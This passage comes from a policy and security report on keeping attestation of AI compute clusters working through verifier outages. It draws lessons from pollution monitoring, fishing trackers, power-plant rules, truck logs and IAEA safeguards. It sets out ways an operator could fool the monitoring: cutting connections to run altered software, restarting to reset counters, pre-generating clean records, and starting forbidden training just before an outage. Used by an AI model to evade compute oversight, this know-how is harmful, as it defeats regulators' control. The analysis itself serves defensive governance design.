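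| AWS EC2, October 2025 | 14 hours | All stop | Servers keep running | Servers keep running |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Over 24 hours | All stop | All stop | Servers probably keep running |

None of these outages involved an attestation verifier, and lists of the year's biggest outages leave out the many short ones. But these outages show that even companies with large engineering teams sometimes need most of a day to restore a service. A regulator that allowed only eight hours would have to expect honest servers to be shut down occasionally.

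A longer lifetime and a longer grace period have the same effect on the unverified interval, but with a grace period the relying party can log each use, alert staff, and allow extra time only when the verifier is down. In the passport model the server collects its own results, so it could discard a failing one, present its last pass until that expires, and then falsely claim that the verifier is not answering. The relying party can prevent this by contacting the verifier itself before allowing any grace.

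An operator could also cause real outages repeatedly. It would pass a check, cut the connection, run altered software for 16 hours, restore the approved software and pass again. Each outage would stay within the limit, but the servers could spend most of their time running altered software. A cap on total grace time per month or year would reduce this, although an honest operator with a bad connection might use up its allowance too.

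### Silence as failure

A dead man's switch can use the same arithmetic with much smaller numbers. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. The paper, a public draft from the non-profit research organisation MITRE and two security companies, would replace a single check at startup with checks that continue for as long as a machine runs.

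In this design, software inside the machine's protected environment collects evidence about the operating system and running programs, every 60 seconds by default. An appraiser, which does the verifier's job, compares the evidence with reference values. It runs inside or next to the same environment, so private data stays there and gigabytes of memory contents don't have to be sent over a network every minute. A program called the publisher then signs the verdict and sends it to the relying party.

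If the machine stops producing evidence, the publisher reports a failure and the machine loses its trusted status. The relying party also treats the machine as untrusted if the publisher stops reporting. Spina and colleagues recommend a window of twice the reporting interval. The default window is 120 seconds, made up of a one-minute result lifetime and a one-minute grace period.

Machines may also hold credentials for communicating with other services. The draft recommends that these last no more than two or three reporting intervals. A machine that went silent could renew a three-minute credential just before the 120 seconds ran out. The renewed credential would then stay valid until about five minutes after the machine's last report, unless revoked sooner.

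Such short windows make the system sensitive to small faults. A machine can miss one report, but the next must arrive on time. A two-minute network fault would make every machine it cuts off untrusted, and a fault lasting slightly more than a minute could make some of them untrusted.

Recovery could take much longer than the fault. The draft recommends withdrawing the encryption keys that a failed machine needs for its work, then setting up a replacement from scratch instead of repairing the machine in place. The replacement must pass a complete check before it receives any keys. This makes sense when malware stopped the machine from responding, but after a faulty network switch, the operator of a training cluster might have to redeploy thousands of healthy servers and would lose any work done since the last save. Spina and colleagues suggest automating recovery for large fleets, with human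 control that depends on how serious the failure is.

In a server with several GPUs, each GPU needs its own report, and if any one of them fails, the whole server fails. If each GPU in a cluster of 10,000 reported every minute, the appraisers would have to process 14.4 million GPU reports a day. The draft leaves capacity planning for this load to each organisation.

The design makes it hard to evade verification by withholding a machine's reports, but it also lets anyone who can block the network shut the machine down. Spina and colleagues exclude denial of service from their threat model, which is reasonable for a customer who would rather lose service than leak medical records. But a rival could stop a regulated cluster by interrupting its reports for only two minutes.

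A regulator could set the reporting interval in days instead of minutes. If machines reported daily and could run for two days after their last report, they would be guaranteed to keep running only through a one-day outage, since the last report could already be a day old when the outage began. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 could have stopped some machines even under that rule. Hourly reports with the same two-day window would guarantee that machines could run through a 47-hour outage.

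### Several verifiers

Another approach is to make outages rarer. This is difficult when a check needs several services at once. NVIDIA's remote verification, for example, relies on the company's reference-value and revocation services. AWS calls a service a "hard dependency" if its interruption directly interrupts whatever relies on it. If a check has three hard dependencies that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three work about 99.7% of the time. The check would be unavailable for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine hours if it needed only one service.

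*Verifier Governance* (2025), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, advises that a verifier be more available than the applications that depend on it. It recommends running several copies in more than one location, spreading requests across them, and limiting each customer's use so that no customer can slow down the others. But the advice is optional, and each customer can decide how much availability to require. If the operator of a regulated cluster had that freedom, it might choose a cheap verifier that often fails.

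*The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers, gives a rule for how much more available the verifier should be. A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for about 53 minutes a year. If it reserves half of that time for faults in five services it depends on, each can be down for about five minutes, which means 99.999% availability. Google therefore expects each critical dependency to have one more nine than the service that uses it. By this rule, a cluster with a 99.9% target would need a verifier with 99.99% availability.

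When a dependency cannot meet that standard, the Google engineers suggest storing its answers, offering a reduced service or failing open. A regulator may not be able to accept failing open, so it has more reason to spend money on backup verifiers.

With three verifiers, the relying party also has to choose a quorum, the minimum number of verifiers that must approve a server. Suppose each verifier works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently. With a quorum of one, the relying party gets no answer only when all three are down, a chance of 0.001³, or one in a billion. With a quorum of two, it gets no answer when at least two are down, a chance of about three in a million.

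| Approvals needed | Average time without an answer per year | Verifiers an attacker must corrupt to get a false pass | Verifiers an attacker must disable to block an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One verifier, no backups | 8.8 hours | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 0.03 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 95 seconds | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 26 hours | 3 | 1 |

With three verifiers, accepting any one approval gives the best availability, but an attacker needs to corrupt only one of them, whichever is easiest, to get a false pass. Requiring all three approvals makes a false pass hardest but lets an attacker stop every check by disabling one verifier. Requiring two of three is a reasonable compromise, and it could reassure governments that don't trust each other's verifiers. With *n* verifiers and a quorum of *k*, an attacker must corrupt *k* to get a false pass or disable *n* − *k*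 + 1 to block an answer.

These figures are much too optimistic because real failures are rarely independent. Suppose 1% of each verifier's downtime comes from a cause that takes down all three. That adds about five minutes a year, which raises the "any one of three" figure from 0.03 seconds to about five minutes and the "any two of three" figure from 95 seconds to about seven minutes. The Google engineers make the same point about three copies of a database, whose real availability falls far short of the theoretical nine nines. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* describes such calculations as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the most reliable conclusion to draw from them is that a system should have fewer dependencies.

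Copies of the same software can fail together because they share bugs. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) traced its Microsoft 365 outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle traffic for Exchange Online, its email service. Maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, but the defect made heavily loaded servers stop responding. The system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere, which would have increased the load on other gateways with the same defect. The outage reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

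Redundancy can also introduce new faults, because copies can interfere with each other. AWS ran three copies of the program that updates the internet addresses for its DynamoDB database, each in a separate group of data centres. In October 2025, one copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting outdated sets, then deleted the one now in use. This left the database without an address and started a 14-hour outage. None of the copies could repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

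Placing verifiers far apart protects against some causes of failure. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their work to other sites. But Google's engineers warn that distant systems can still fail together, and that two different systems near each other may be safer than two copies of one system far apart. Verifiers with different software, operators and network connections would therefore serve a regulator better than identical copies around the world.

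Even a varied set of verifiers has shared weaknesses. All of them may need the same revocation data from NVIDIA. They also depend on the cluster's internet connection, so an operator who unplugs it cuts off every verifier at once, regardless of how many the quorum requires. Extra verifiers protect against accidents and outsiders who attack a verifier, but not against the operator.

Average downtime is also a poor guide to how long each outage lasts. An average of 8.8 hours a year could come from a five-minute fault every three or four days or a 14-hour outage every 19 months. A one-hour grace period would cover all of the short faults but only the first hour of the long outage.

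### Checking stored evidence later

A server can keep producing evidence while the verifier is down, then send it after the outage. Suppose a server signs a record of its measurements every ten minutes and the verifier is down from 10:00 to 16:00. The server stores 36 records, numbered 101 to 136. When the verifier returns, it checks every signature, makes sure no number is missing, and compares the measurements with its reference values. If all 36 pass, the verifier has recovered most of what it missed.

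Spina and colleagues designed their message format for live reporting, but it has much of what deferred checking needs. Each message has a timestamp, a number that only goes up, and a signature from a key that attestation ties to a protected environment. They also suggest that organisations can use event-storage systems that keep messages in order and replay them for auditors.

To stop an attacker from resending old messages, the relying party rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. If the server sent record 137 as soon as the connection returned, the relying party would then reject the 36 stored records as old. The server would have to send those records first, or the relying party would need a separate procedure for late records.

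The draft also keeps raw evidence inside the machine's protected environment and sends out only verdicts. During an outage, the appraiser may not receive notice that a manufacturer has just revoked a certificate. A regulator could correct for this later only if the machine had saved the original measurements along with the verdicts.

Deferred checking works when the verifier was down but the evidence survived. If records 118 to 120 are missing, the verifier can detect the gap from the numbering, but it has no direct record of what the server was running during those 30 minutes. It also may not be able to tell from the gap whether a disk fault or a deliberate deletion caused it.

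Later evidence may sometimes narrow the gap. If the server has a security chip like Azure's, which keeps its measurements until the next restart, record 121 would cover anything the chip had measured during the gap. This does not help if the chip never measured the relevant program or if the server restarted.

Restarts create another opportunity for cheating, because the message numbers in MITRE's design reset each time. An operator could restart a server with altered software, run it without keeping records, and then restart the approved version. The records from before and after would each look complete. To detect this, the verifier would need a count of restarts that the operator cannot change.

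The verifier must also be able to check when the server made each record. The verifier cannot send a fresh nonce while it is down, so an operator who controlled the server's clock could produce a day's worth of clean records in advance and then run other software. A trusted clock would prevent this, as would regular epoch markers from a separate service that was still working.

The backlog of records is probably a larger problem than storage, because signed measurements are small. If 10,000 servers each made a record every minute during a 14-hour outage, the verifier would receive 8.4 million records when it returned. The surge could bring it down again unless the servers sent their records at staggered times. The verifier should also log which rules it applied to each late record, since its reference values may have changed since the record was made. The Confidential Computing Consortium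 already requires tamper-evident logs of a verifier's policies and decisions.

Stored evidence, like Google's logs of unchecked images, can expose a violation but cannot prevent it. Storing it is more useful when the harm builds up slowly or the regulator can still impose a penalty.

### Old work continues, new work waits

A relying party can also let current work continue during an outage but refuse anything new. Microsoft does this with Entra ID, its login service for Microsoft 365 and other applications. If Entra's main service fails, a backup renews access for people who are already logged in but does not start new sessions. According to Microsoft's *Resilience defaults*, these renewals account for more than 90% of Entra's authentications, so the backup can handle most of the demand.

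Microsoft's *Backup authentication system* limits the backup to people who have logged in to the same application on the same device within the past three days and have not changed their password or had their access revoked since then. Guests from other organisations cannot use the backup. A company can search its login records to see whose access the backup renewed.

Renewals are harder when a company's rules depend on current information, such as a person's role, their location or the risk that their account has been stolen. The backup cannot look these up during an outage. By default, it uses the information from the start of the session, a setting Microsoft calls "resilience defaults". An administrator can turn this off for an individual rule, and the backup then refuses access whenever it lacks current information.

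For example, a company might require a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, for administrators. An employee logs in one morning, becomes an administrator at noon, and needs a renewal during an outage at one o'clock. By default, the backup uses the morning's information, so it does not ask for the second step. With the default turned off, it refuses the renewal.

The stricter setting may block more people than the company expects, because the backup cannot check who has the administrator role and so also blocks ordinary employees from the same application. Microsoft recommends leaving the default on, or applying a strict rule to named individuals instead of a role. A company that has chosen the strict setting but wants to use the backup during an outage must change the setting before the outage starts.

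The default can override security rules. In Microsoft's example, a website requires a new login every hour, but the backup extends the session anyway. But Microsoft also lists login-frequency rules among those that reduce the backup's protection, so companies can't be sure from the documentation how such a rule will behave. The backup receives notices that someone's access has been revoked, but it cannot check whether an authority has recently revoked a login certificate. Administrators who need to act quickly have to end the session themselves.

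Microsoft tries to prevent the main service and the backup from failing together. *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service* (Azure Active Directory is Entra's former name) describes the backup as running in a "decorrelated" cloud with separate network paths. Microsoft tests the backup every month, but not for every customer each time, and customers cannot test it themselves. A company may therefore discover a mistake in its settings only during a real outage.

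In an AI cluster, the equivalent rule would let servers that had recently passed attestation finish their current jobs, but would not admit new servers or start new jobs. A hostile outsider would gain less from causing an outage, because the outage would delay the operator's next project without stopping the current one. Longer outages would do more harm, since servers that crashed could not rejoin and a large training job might stall if it could not replace them. An emergency "break-glass" override could help with urgent repairs.

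The operator could exploit the rule by choosing what to start before the connection is lost. It could launch a forbidden training run, cut the connection, and let the run continue as existing work. It could also keep a general-purpose program running on every server and send it new instructions during the outage, so that new work never appeared as a new job. A regulator would need to define new work by what the servers are computing, but ordinary attestation shows only which software they have loaded. If the regulator couldn't do that, it would need a time limit on existing work, like Entra's three days, after which the servers must pass a check or stop.

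## Do monitored parties cause outages, and how do regulators treat missing data?

An operator can defeat several of these designs by cutting the connection at a convenient moment. Attestation of AI clusters is too new for us to know how often operators would do this, but other industries have used automatic monitoring for decades. Researchers have studied whether monitors in those industries fail at random, and regulators have written detailed rules for missing records.

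### Air monitors that stop on bad days

In the United States, local governments run many of the monitors that measure outdoor air pollution, and they have reasons to want low readings. If the readings exceed federal limits, the state has to produce a detailed plan for cleaning the air, and factories in the area may have to install expensive equipment.

In many places, monitors for fine particles run only one day in six, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance, so no one has to switch a monitor off to create a gap in the data. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less, on monitored days.

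Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for gaps in pollution data that local governments had created themselves. The study began with a monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse. In September 2013, officials closed lanes at the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing enormous traffic jams. The monitor was off and missed the peak in pollution. Zou told Resources Radio, a podcast from Resources for the Future, that an EPA investigation had attributed the outage to an equipment fault, possibly in a wireless router. Zou doubted this because the roof held several devices and only the particle monitor seemed to have failed.

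One coincidence cannot settle the question, so Mu and colleagues tested for a pattern. Local governments issue public alerts when they forecast bad air quality, which is when an official would have had a reason to turn off a monitor. If monitors break down at random, they should miss no more readings on alert days than on other days. But the Jersey City monitor's sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days. According to Zou, there were about 21 alerts in the period. Readings became scarcer as an alert approached, were scarcest on the day of the alert, and then returned to normal.

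Mu and colleagues then applied the test to more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that behaved in a similar way. Some monitors would look suspicious by chance, so the researchers used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests. They also considered whether dirty air might make the equipment fail, but Zou said American pollution is too mild for that. The evidence is only about timing, so it doesn't establish who turned off a particular monitor or why.

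A gap on high-pollution days benefited the monitored party because regulators averaged only the readings they received. Suppose the air contains 10 units of pollution on eight days and 40 units on two. The true average is 16, but if the monitor is off on the two bad days, the official average is 10. Zou pointed out in the Resources interview that leaving out the missing days amounts to assuming they were average days.

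### Fishing vessels that go silent

Ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS) to prevent collisions. Researchers also use the signals to look for illegal fishing, but a crew can switch its transmitter off. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues searched 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019 for gaps that looked deliberate (*Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, 2022).

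To exclude innocent gaps, the researchers left out waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where crowded signals interfere with each other, and areas where satellites received few messages. They also ignored gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies. They counted a remaining gap as deliberate only if the vessel's signal had been coming through well, with at least 14 messages in the 12 hours before the gap. When they tested this rule on gaps with known causes, it wrongly flagged 3.7% of the innocent ones. Of all the gaps it flagged, 86% were deliberate.

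Welch and colleagues found 55,368 suspected switch-offs, which hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of all fishing-vessel activity in the waters they studied. The lower figure counts at most two weeks of each gap, and the higher one counts the whole gap. More than 40% of the vessels had at least one suspected switch-off. Tuna boats that use large encircling nets had the largest share of activity hidden, between 10.7% and 20.6%.

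Some of these vessels were probably breaking the law. Switch-offs were common where refrigerated cargo ships were waiting, which suggests that crews were hiding transfers of fish between ships. Such transfers can be legal, but they also let crews mix illegal catch with legal catch. Switch-offs were also common just outside the waters where a country controls fishing. The *Oyang 77* stopped transmitting nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and Argentina charged it with fishing there illegally.

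Other crews had better reasons for turning off AIS. Tuna boats often did so near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea, where pirates could use the signal to find them. Trawlers tended to do so over rich fishing grounds, probably to hide from competitors. Off Alaska, US authorities could still follow the trawlers through a separate government tracking system, so those crews were hiding from each other rather than from the regulator. Many countries also allow vessels to turn off AIS in some circumstances.

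Equipment and reception problems cause many more gaps than the filtered data suggest. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes most of the hidden vessel activity to technical causes such as poor satellite coverage, and only 11% to 16% to deliberate switch-offs. A regulator there who treated every silent hour as deliberate would have been wrong at least 84% of the time. Ignoring every silent hour, however, would have let vessels like the *Oyang 77* hide their activity whenever they liked.

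### An outage caused by an outsider

Local officials and fishing crews control the equipment that monitors them. A third party can also gain from an outage, as in internet routing. Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach, and a dishonest network can divert traffic by announcing addresses that belong to someone else. To prevent this, address owners publish signed records of which networks may announce their addresses. Other networks download the records and reject announcements that conflict with them.

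A network that cannot download the records continues without the check, because its engineers prefer unverified connections to none. Hlavacek, Jeitner and colleagues (2022), in *Stalloris*, showed that an attacker could exploit this by preventing the records from arriving, then announce false addresses as if the protection did not exist. The same researchers report in APNIC's *Stalloris* (2022) that all the checking software they evaluated in early 2021 was vulnerable and that developers have since fixed the problems.

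This demonstration by researchers shows that such an attack was possible, but not that criminals used it. The fail-open rule created the reason for the attack. Under a rule that rejected unverified announcements, blocking the records would have disconnected some networks, which might suit someone who wanted to cause disruption but would not help anyone divert their traffic.

### Three responses to a missing record

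Regulators who know that some data gaps are deliberate and most are innocent respond by stopping the activity, assuming the worst about the missing period, or requiring a substitute record. Most of their rules combine two or more of these responses.

| What regulators monitor | Substitute record | Assumption about the gap | When the activity must stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US power-plant emissions | Readings from a certified backup monitor | Emissions were high, especially if the plant often loses data | No stop required |
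| US truck drivers' hours | Paper logs | None | In effect after eight days, unless the company repairs the device or gets more time |
| Tuna vessels in the western and central Pacific | Position reported by hand every six hours | None | After 30 days, or 45 in exceptional circumstances |
| EU fishing vessels | Position reported by hand every four hours | None | When the manual reports stop, or at the end of the trip |
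| Iran's nuclear material | A report from Iran, which inspectors then need to verify | None | No automatic stop |

### Power plants: assuming the worst

The EPA's Acid Rain Program limits the total sulphur dioxide that American power plants may emit. Each plant must hold enough tradable allowances to cover its emissions, which instruments in its chimneys measure continuously. If hours with missing data counted as zero emissions, a broken instrument could save a plant money by reducing the number of allowances it needs.

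Part 75 of the environmental regulations instead makes the plant fill in every missing hour. The value depends on how long the outage lasts and on the monitor's availability. According to eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, availability is normally the share of the previous 8,760 operating hours with valid readings. That is a year for a plant that never shuts down. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* divides availability into four bands:

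| Monitor availability | Value for each missing hour in a short outage | Value for each missing hour in a longer outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: the average of the readings just before and just after the outage | The higher of that average and the 90th percentile of the previous 720 valid hours |
| 90% to just under 95% | Up to eight hours: the same average | The higher of that average and the 95th percentile of the previous 720 valid hours |
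| 80% to just under 90% | The highest reading in the previous 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could potentially produce | The same |

Suppose a plant runs without stopping and has never lost an hour of data. Its monitor then breaks and stays broken for 80 days. The reading is 200 parts per million (ppm) just before the outage and 220 ppm just after it, for an average of 210 ppm. In the 720 hours before the outage, the 90th percentile was 300 ppm, meaning the plant stayed at or below that level for 90% of those hours. The 95th percentile was 340 ppm and the highest reading was 500 ppm. The most the plant could produce is 2,000 ppm.

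If an engineer had repaired the monitor within 24 hours, the plant would have reported 210 ppm for each missing hour. Because the plant must recalculate availability every hour, the 80-day outage passes through all four bands:

| Part of the outage | Availability | Value the plant reports for each hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours 1–438 | 95% or more | 300 ppm |
| Hours 439–876 | 90% to just under 95% | 340 ppm |
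| Hours 877–1,752 | 80% to just under 90% | 500 ppm |
| Hours 1,753–1,920 | Below 80% | 2,000 ppm |

If the true concentration stayed at 210 ppm and the gas flow did not change, the plant would report about 2.6 times its real emissions over the whole outage, and more than nine times in the last week. The lost hours would also stay in the calculation for a year, so for more than nine months after the repair, the plant would have to report 2,000 ppm during even a one-hour fault.

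A plant can avoid these values if it has other evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires no substitute data if a certified backup monitor was working, and those hours count towards availability. A plant with equipment that removes sulphur dioxide can also report a lower value in the bottom two bands if it can show that the equipment was working properly. For example, in the band from 80% to 90%, it can use the highest reading from hours when the equipment was controlling emissions.

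The rule applies whether or not anyone caused the outage. An honest plant with an unreliable monitor pays as much as a plant that switched its monitor off, and both have a reason to buy a backup monitor. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent, and the plant can keep generating electricity.

However, the rule is lenient towards plants with good records, which a dishonest operator could exploit. A plant that runs all year could have eighteen 24-hour outages, each filled in with the average of the hours on either side, and still have an availability just above 95%. The operator could turn off the cleaning equipment during those outages and emit far more than usual while reporting only the normal amount, unless the excess showed up in some other record.

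Three of the four bands also rely on the plant's own past readings, so if the monitor is always off during the plant's dirtiest hours, even the highest recorded value will be too low. Only the bottom band uses a figure that does not depend on those readings.

Some evidence suggests that the approach works. In an interview with Resources, Zou said that plants in the Acid Rain Program deliver data at a rate well above 90% and attributed this to the strict rule, but this was not a measured effect. Plants might have kept their monitors running anyway, and a high rate does not show that the remaining gaps are innocent. Mu and colleagues nevertheless consider filling in missing values a possible way to deter local governments from switching off air monitors, along with satellite measurements that the governments do not control.

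### Trucks: paper logs and a deadline

American truck drivers may work only a limited number of hours, and an electronic logging device (ELD) connected to the engine records when the truck is moving. The device must also detect its own faults. Under guidance from the federal trucking regulator, FMCSA's *ELD Malfunctions and Data Diagnostic Events FAQs* (2022), the device has a malfunction if the truck is driven for a total of 30 minutes in a day while the device has no power.

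A driver whose electronic logging device (ELD) malfunctions may continue working. The regulation, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *ELD malfunctions and data diagnostic events* (2026), gives the driver 24 hours to notify the trucking company in writing. The driver also has to write out a record for that day and the previous seven days, unless those records already exist or the device can still produce them. The driver then keeps a paper log until the device works again, and police or inspectors can ask to see it.

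The company has eight days to repair or replace the device. If it needs more time, it must apply for an extension within five days of the driver's notice, identify each broken device, and explain what it has done to get it repaired. A company that submits a complete application can continue under the same conditions until the agency decides. Otherwise, the driver cannot use paper logs for more than eight days after the malfunction (J. J. Keller, 2024).

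This suits accidental faults, because a truck full of food can keep driving when a cable comes loose. It is weaker against a company that wants its drivers to work illegal hours. The company could disable a device just before a busy week, and the driver, who writes the paper log, could easily make false entries. The regulation does not shorten the deadline or add an inspection for a truck whose device breaks repeatedly. Neither the regulation nor the guidance contains evidence about how often companies abuse the eight days.

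### Fishing vessels: report by hand or return to port

Governments track many fishing vessels through vessel monitoring systems, which send positions privately to the authorities. Unlike AIS, these systems are not meant to be switched off at sea. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages tuna fishing across much of the Pacific, has a procedure for vessels that stop reporting on the high seas.

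Under WCPFC's *CMM 2014-02 9a VMS SSPs 5.4*, the commission's staff step in when two expected position reports in a row fail to arrive from a vessel. They first try to restore the connection and check whether the vessel is still reporting to another tracking system, which would show that its equipment works. If they cannot restore it, the vessel's home government tells the captain to report the position manually every six hours. If automatic reports have not resumed after 30 days, the government must order the vessel to stop fishing, put away its gear and return to port. The vessel cannot fish on the high seas again until the commission confirms that the equipment works.

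The home government can allow another 15 days in exceptional circumstances, such as a satellite fault. During that time, the captain must report every four hours instead of every six. A captain who wanted to fish illegally could still send false positions for the first 30 days, long enough for a fishing trip to do a lot of damage.

The commission gives its members an average score of 100% for following this rule in 2013 and 2024. The score measures whether governments have made the rule binding and described how they enforce it. It does not measure whether captains reported truthfully or fewer vessels went silent.

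The European Union requires reports more often and acts sooner if they stop. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Council Regulation (EC) No 1224/2009* (2025), which has applied since 10 January 2026, requires a captain whose tracking device fails to report the vessel's position at least every four hours. Captains who miss these reports must send the data immediately or return to port. The authorities store manual positions in a way that distinguishes them from automatic ones.

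A captain who keeps reporting can finish the trip, but the vessel must then normally stay in port until its home government confirms that the device works. The government can make exceptions, for example when a replacement is late. Foreign vessels that do not send manual reports must send them at once or leave EU waters.

The European Commission also has a rule for repeated gaps, which a limit on the length of each outage would miss. A gap counts if the authorities receive no automatic data for at least 12 hours or if required manual reports do not arrive. After more than three gaps in a calendar year, the vessel's home government must have the device thoroughly checked and investigate whether someone has tampered with it. An honest captain with faulty equipment faces an inspection but no automatic punishment for the gaps. The rule is too recent to show whether it reduces them.

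Both fishing rules work because a vessel can safely stow its nets and sail home, though it loses some catch. Power plants are harder to stop because people need the electricity, which may explain why the EPA made missing data expensive instead.

### Iran: when inspectors lose track

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors measure the material and then use seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has moved it since. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record breaks, the earlier measurement no longer shows how much material is there.

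In September 2021, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that Iran had not responded to requests for access to monitoring equipment. According to the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, Grossi said the agency was losing confidence that it could maintain continuity of knowledge. Western governments dropped a planned formal rebuke after Iran agreed to extend some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. The threat of a rebuke may have helped persuade Iran, although it was also negotiating with the same governments about a wider nuclear agreement.

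A much larger gap opened in June 2025. On 12 June, Iran told the agency about a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran. The United States later joined the bombing. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

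The IAEA responded by asking for a substitute record and for access to check it. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the sites unaffected by the bombing, according to the IAEA (2025). That month the agency's board called on Iran to report "without delay" on its enriched uranium and the bombed sites. Grossi said the aim was to restore continuity of knowledge, as reported in Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025).

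A year later, Iran had still not let the bombed sites be visited by inspectors, who could not verify its stock of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. Iran argues that it cannot discuss inspections while the US president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). It also worries that information from inspections might leak. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

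When data on Iran's uranium are missing, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can only report what it does not know, describe the gap as a proliferation concern, and leave its member states to decide on a response. It cannot stop Iran's nuclear programme, or substitute an assumed quantity of uranium for the missing data and charge Iran for it. The measures available to the agency have not restored access to the bombed sites.

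The case also shows why a rule that depends on who caused an outage can be hard to apply. Foreign governments started this outage by bombing the sites, and Iran then prolonged it by keeping inspectors out. Iran can plausibly cite safety, but it could do the same if it were hiding uranium. Excusing every gap that an outsider started would excuse this one indefinitely, while punishing Iran from the first day would have let the countries that bombed it put it in violation.

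Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to determine what had happened to the uranium. If they found all of it, they could measure it and start a new record. If some was missing, they would have to work out whether the bombs had buried or scattered it or whether somebody had moved it during the gap in monitoring.

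## What does each default reward?

Anyone who benefits when an attestation check gets no answer has an incentive to prevent one. For an AI cluster, the parties likely to have this incentive are an operator with something to hide, an outsider who wants the cluster stopped, and the party that issues the attestation results.

### Who gains from an outage

| Party | What it can block | If machines fail open | If machines fail closed |
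| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An operator hiding a violation | Its own machines and the network on its premises | Gains, because forbidden work continues unseen | Loses, because its own cluster stops |
| A rival or attacker | Links outside the premises, or the verifier if it can flood it | Gains little, unless it has also tampered with the machines | Gains, because the cluster stops |
| The verifier, or the government behind it | The attestation results | Gains nothing and can no longer see the cluster | Gains leverage, because it can stop the cluster by withholding results |

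An operator usually controls its own network path and can block the check at will, like the attackers in Langley's account of soft-fail browsers. The operator's government might also be involved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns of a substantial risk that some parties to such an agreement would see a strategic benefit in breaking it.

The outsider's opportunity is clearest in designs that fail closed by default. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits into each AI chip, all of which stop working unless they have recently received a licence from an authoriser. An attacker could block legitimate work by cutting the connection that carries the licences, or disable the chips permanently by destroying the keys that sign them. Petrie's remedies include backup keys in several places and licences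 that last for days, so that staff have time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a physical storage device.

How much an outsider gains from halting a cluster depends on what it wants. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that are developing advanced AI, one six months behind the other. In an illustrative example, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, so halting the leader's clusters for a day would hardly help the follower catch up. A company that sells computing time could lose customers within hours of a halt, which gives a commercial rival or an extortionist a more immediate motive.

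A verifier can cause an outage by withholding results. During a trade dispute, for example, a government could withhold results from another country's clusters and blame a technical fault. Petrie leaves open who would authorise the chips, but suggests requiring several independent key holders to cooperate so that a thief cannot issue licences with one stolen key. As with a quorum of verifiers, a holder whose approval is essential could still withhold it.

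### What silence reveals

A regulator deciding whether to assume that a silent operator is guilty faces a question similar to one economists have studied about sellers who know more than their customers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing. A seller with 100 apples would disclose the number to get the highest price, so a silent seller must have 99 or fewer. But then a seller with 99 would disclose too, and so on down. Buyers conclude that a silent seller's box is empty, so any seller with apples is better off disclosing how many.

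Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can omit facts but not misstate them, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Signed evidence resembles the salesman's facts because an operator can withhold it but should not be able to forge it. If every operator could always attest, those with machines that would pass would attest, and the regulator could treat the rest as violators.

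The argument requires that buyers can detect when a seller is withholding information. Milgrom suggested studying sellers who might have less information than buyers suppose, but did not pursue the idea. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked the related question of why company managers withhold information that would affect their share price. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the result, full disclosure breaks down when a sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none.

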